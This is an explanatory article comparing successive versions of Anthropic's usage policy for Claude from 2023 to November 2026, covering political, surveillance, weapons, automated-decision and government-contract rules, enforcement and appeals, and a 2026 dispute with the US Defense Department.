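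Anthropic now publishes how to appeal a ban. Its help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. The company promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline.

The low success rate of appeals before 2026 could mean that Anthropic made few mistakes or that it was reluctant to admit them. The 42,000 successful appeals in the first half of 2026 are stronger evidence of mistakes, because Anthropic itself overturned those bans. The true number of mistaken bans may be much higher, since appeals amounted to only 3% to 5% of bans in each period.

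## What the June 2024 rewrite changed

In the June 2024 Usage Policy, Anthropic dropped the separate list of business bans. The new document had twelve sets of bans that applied to everyone, seven high-risk use cases that Anthropic allowed only with extra safeguards, and a short set of disclosure rules. Of the seven old business bans, five became bans for everyone and two became high-risk use cases.

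| Subject | September 2023 | June 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning and lobbying | Ban for businesses | Ban for everyone | Widened |
| Social scoring | Ban for businesses | Ban for everyone | Widened |
| Battlefield management, facial recognition, predictive policing | Ban for businesses | Ban for everyone, as forms of tracking without consent | Mostly widened |
| Critical infrastructure | No specific ban | Ban on disruption and break-ins | Added |
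| Emotion recognition, biometric categorization | No specific ban | Ban | Added |
| Censorship for governments | No specific ban | Ban | Added |
| Jailbreaking | No specific ban | Ban unless Anthropic approves | Added |
| Weapons | Design, market, help distribute, utilize | Produce, modify, design, market, distribute | Reworded |
| Police exceptions | US agencies only | Any law enforcement organization | Reworded |
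| Sports betting | Ban | No mention | Dropped |
| Automated lending, hiring and housing decisions | Ban for businesses | High-risk use cases | Loosened |

Anthropic also removed the phrase "in connection with", which had made the 2023 bans so broad. This had a limited effect, because many of the new bans cover anyone who "facilitates" the conduct, and the items under each heading are still only examples.

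### Business bans that became bans for everyone

Companies already faced these bans, so the move mattered mainly to individuals. The 2024 rules prohibited a volunteer from drafting a candidate's leaflet on claude.ai, which the 2023 rules had allowed. Read literally, the new text also prohibited a citizen from having Claude polish a letter to a legislator about a bill, because it defined lobbying to include "direct communication with officials". The ban on advocacy covered any political "issue or position" as well as candidates and parties.

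The rewrite moved the social scoring clause without changing its wording. The clause now applied to a private landlord who asked Claude to rate prospective tenants' trustworthiness. It was still unclear whether an online marketplace could rate its sellers.

The surveillance rules became narrower in one respect. Anthropic merged the business ban on tracking people with the general one, and the merged ban applied only to tracking without consent. A shop was therefore less likely to break the rules by using facial recognition on customers who had agreed to it, though a sign on the door might not count as agreement. The merged ban also added "emotional state" and left out groups and "behavior". Someone who used Claude to follow a stranger's shopping habits therefore had a better defense than before, unless the data was private and fell under a separate privacy ban.

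### The new bans

Some of the additions only spelled out what Anthropic already prohibited. The new critical infrastructure section includes power grids, water treatment, voting machines and military bases, but it's hard to think of an attack on any of them that the old text allowed. Shutting down a power grid, for example, would have broken the 2023 bans on illegal activity and on compromising computer systems.

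The additions that covered lawful activity made more difference. Anthropic banned building or supporting systems that infer people's emotions, with no exception for consent. A call center could no longer use Claude to detect angry callers, and on a literal reading, a hotel could not use Claude to sort guests' emails by mood, which is a routine job for a language model.

Anthropic also banned sorting people by their biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. The list of traits closely matches one in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in the spring of 2024, around the time Anthropic opened claude.ai to European users. The timing and wording suggest that Anthropic was preparing for the Act.

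The censorship ban applied to identifying content to censor "on behalf of a government organization". A contractor could not use Claude to find posts for a ministry to remove, but a newspaper could still use it to moderate its comment section.

The ban on jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, had an exception for uses that Anthropic approved. Safety researchers who had asked for protection could now cite this exception, but they still needed Anthropic's permission. Anthropic similarly limited its ban on training AI models with Claude's output to "unauthorized" training, so the shop that wanted to build its own spam filter could ask for permission.

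### The weapons clause and the police exceptions

Anthropic added "produce" and "modify", which closed a gap that might have let a factory use Claude to schedule rifle production. It also removed "utilize", so a contractor who used Claude to direct artillery fire would no longer break the weapons clause, but would still break the ban on facilitating violence and probably the one on battlefield management. The deletion therefore mattered mainly for uses that hurt nobody, such as target practice.

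The June 2024 rewrite stopped naming US agencies in the police exceptions. This allowed a Norwegian police force, for example, to have Claude summarize its internal reports, which the 2023 policy did not permit. Anthropic also added internal training to the list of permitted back-office work and mentioned human trafficking cases in the exception for missing persons.

### How much the rules on automated decisions loosened

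The June 2024 rewrite moved lending, hiring and housing decisions from the banned list to the high-risk list. This was a small concession in practice, because a qualified professional had to review any "subjective" decision about an individual before it became final. The business also had to disclose that it was using Anthropic's services to inform its decisions.

Both the 2023 and 2024 policies prohibited a bank from letting Claude refuse personal loans with nobody checking. The 2023 policy required a loan officer to make the decision, while the 2024 policy let Claude make it if an officer reviewed it. The difference is real, but an officer who approves Claude's decisions all day does much the same job as one who follows its recommendations all day.

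The June 2024 rewrite made the rules stricter for banks that already complied. Under the 2023 policy, a bank probably had no further duties if a loan officer read Claude's summary and then made the decision. The rewrite required the bank to tell applicants it used AI, and if Claude recommended an outcome, the officer had to be a qualified professional. The same requirements applied to employers who used Claude to screen résumés, because Anthropic named résumé screening as a high-risk use.

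The word "subjective", which Anthropic did not define, may have loosened the policy most. A lender could argue that rejecting everyone below a fixed income is an objective decision that needs no review. That argument would have failed under the 2023 ban, which covered all automated decisions on eligibility. However, a lender would have little need for a language model to apply such a simple rule.

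Anthropic also changed the review requirement for professional advice. It had covered any content that reached the consumer, but in 2024 Anthropic required review only for advice, recommendations and subjective decisions, and encouraged it for everything else. A financial adviser's chatbot could probably explain what an index fund is without anyone checking the answer. Anthropic also extended the requirement to insurance, academic testing and admissions, and automatically published journalism. It exempted wellness advice on matters such as sleep and diet.

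### New wording on enforcement

The list of sanctions became harsher. The 2023 list began with a warning, while the 2024 list ran from throttling (limiting how much someone can use the service) to suspension and termination. Anthropic could still send warnings but no longer listed them.

Anthropic also said in the new policy that its Trust and Safety team would use "detections and monitoring" to enforce the rules. This was more open than the 2023 text, but the phrase gives little detail about who reads what.

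Anthropic removed its invitation to email questions about whether a use was allowed. That was a loss for careful customers because many clauses were still open to interpretation.

### Contracts with government customers

A new paragraph said that Anthropic could sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapted the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic had to judge the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate to mitigate the potential harms. The clause was not limited to the US. It did not exempt any ban from such changes or require Anthropic to publish the contract's terms.

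Anthropic's commercial terms already allowed signed amendments, so the clause probably gave the company no new legal power. Its main effect was to warn readers that the published bans might not apply to a government.

The clause was most likely in the rewrite from the start, since it appears in the archived text that Anthropic labels as effective on 6 June 2024. But *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the policy's version history lists another text effective on 26 June 2024. *Expanding Access to Claude for Government* (Best of AI, 2024) gives the same date for Anthropic's announcement of its exceptions for government agencies. Anthropic could have added the clause for the announcement and later archived the wrong text under the earlier date. The label is stronger evidence than the matching dates, but a copy of the page saved between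 6 and 25 June would settle the question.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the exceptions allowed "carefully selected" agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. The examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomats to act. Such work often involves tracking people without their consent, which the public policy banned.

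All other restrictions stayed in place, including those on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and "the design or use of weapons". The last phrase is odd, because Anthropic had just removed "utilize" from its weapons clause. Anthropic evidently believed its policy still banned using weapons, which suggests it did not intend to loosen the rule by deleting the word.

The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's system for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. Anthropic introduced Level 3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so it would have had to revise this condition for agencies to use that model under the exceptions.

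Klyman's warning about privately negotiated contracts applies especially here, because the public cannot compare a government's use of Claude with rules it has not seen. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, which draws on reporting by the news site Semafor, by contrast describes law enforcement agencies that felt stifled by the usage policy and a Trump administration annoyed at Anthropic's refusal to allow surveillance. Anthropic said in the clause itself that the policy struck the best balance between useful applications and potential harm.

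### Anthropic's summary of the rewrite

Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* summarized the key changes for users in three points, each of which left out something a customer would have wanted to know.

- **More detail on who the policy covered.** Anthropic said it had "refined and restructured" the policy. It did not say that five bans for businesses now applied to individuals.
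- **High-risk use cases.** Anthropic said that these had additional requirements because they posed an elevated risk of harm. A reader would think that the rules on lending and hiring had only become stricter, when Anthropic had also lifted a ban.
- **New disclosure requirements.** Anthropic presented these as a way to help people understand that they were interacting with an AI. But businesses with customer-facing chatbots already had to disclose this in 2023. What was new was the rule for products serving minors, along with the wider range of high-risk decisions that a business had to disclose.

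The summary did not mention the new bans, sports betting, foreign police forces or government contracts, although these changes determined whether some customers could use Claude at all.

In a note dated 28 May 2024, Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* described the policy update as providing "greater clarity". This understates the change, which stopped individuals from using Claude to campaign. The rule on minors was part of a wider change. Website Planet's *Anthropic Defines Rules for Kids To Use Its AI* reported that Anthropic had not previously let customers open their Claude-based products to anyone under 18.

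### The September 2025 revision

Anthropic narrowed the broad political ban in its next major revision, which took effect on 15 September 2025. Users had told Anthropic that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules prohibited deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting. The volunteer could again use Claude to draft the leaflet, and so could the party, as long as it didn't tailor the leaflet to individual voters.

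The weapons clause now named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as high-yield explosives. The Verge's *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* noted that Anthropic had not highlighted this change in its announcement. BrainAI Pro's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025) described the explosives rule as going beyond the earlier ban. That is doubtful, because Anthropic had banned help with designing "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials" since 2023. The rules had never allowed help with weapons such as nerve agents, but the revision made the worst cases explicit.

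Anthropic also reworded the law enforcement section but said the new wording did not change what was allowed. The policy still restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over two limits on military use of Claude. AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China linked access* reports that Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons in its contracts with the department. Anthropic argued that using AI for such surveillance could undermine democratic freedoms, but it supported lawful foreign intelligence and partially autonomous systems.

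Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at the Pentagon on 24 February, according to The Greek Courier (2026). The meeting did not resolve the dispute. Three days later, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security because the company would not remove the two restrictions, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks company policies. The designation can restrict federal purchases from a company or subject them to closer scrutiny.

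Anthropic's public usage policy was much stricter than the two limits in the dispute, though some accounts, including The Greek Courier's, describe those limits as the policy's content. The policy banned designing any weapon, whether or not a human controlled it, and tracking anyone without consent, at home or abroad. The dispute makes sense only if the Pentagon's contracts had already relaxed many of those bans, leaving the two limits as the ones Anthropic would not give up.

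Anthropic also said that defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations as well as intelligence analysis. In June 2024, the only exception it had announced was for foreign intelligence analysis. Some cyber operations are defensive and would not have needed an exception, but planning military operations is hard to reconcile with the public ban on facilitating violence. Anthropic had therefore probably widened the exceptions in the meantime.

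### The version of November 2026

The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes were meant to clarify existing rules, but several rules differ substantially from the June 2024 text.

The weapons section is now much more detailed. Anthropic bans developing or operating software for weapons, including for targeting and fire control, which restores much of what the word "utilize" had covered in the 2023 policy. It also bans mounting weapons on drones and other vehicles. Anthropic had found several attempts to develop weapons guidance or control software with Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Verge.

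The rewrite loosened the rules on the weapons trade. Anthropic no longer bans marketing weapons, and it bans selling them only where the sale is illegal or gets around controls such as export licences. A gun shop can now have Claude write an advertisement, which the 2023 policy did not allow. The new policy also states that it does not categorically exclude any industry, so an arms manufacturer can use Claude for its payroll.

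The ban on tracking people without consent now extends to their property, online activities and associations, and to the analysis of data that someone has already collected. Covering existing data matters because a government can monitor people by searching old records without following them in real time. The list of examples still includes battlefield management. Anthropic also bans building or improving tools for prohibited surveillance.

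The rewrite clarified some cases that were doubtful under the 2023 text. A bank may screen accounts for fraud if its customers have agreed to it. A marketplace may rate its sellers' trustworthiness if it notifies them. Police may use Claude unless the application impairs people's rights or breaks another ban, but they may not use it even to suggest whom to investigate or arrest. The 2023 clause on criminal justice named only parole and sentencing.

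The political rules now focus almost entirely on deception. Anthropic removed the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting", as Rijo points out. InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026) gives translating voting instructions as an example of legitimate work that the old ban blocked. A party may now have Claude write a different leaflet for each group of voters, provided that the leaflets are truthful and show who is behind them. The same request would have broken the 2023 ban, which applied to businesses, and the June 2024 ban, which applied to everyone.
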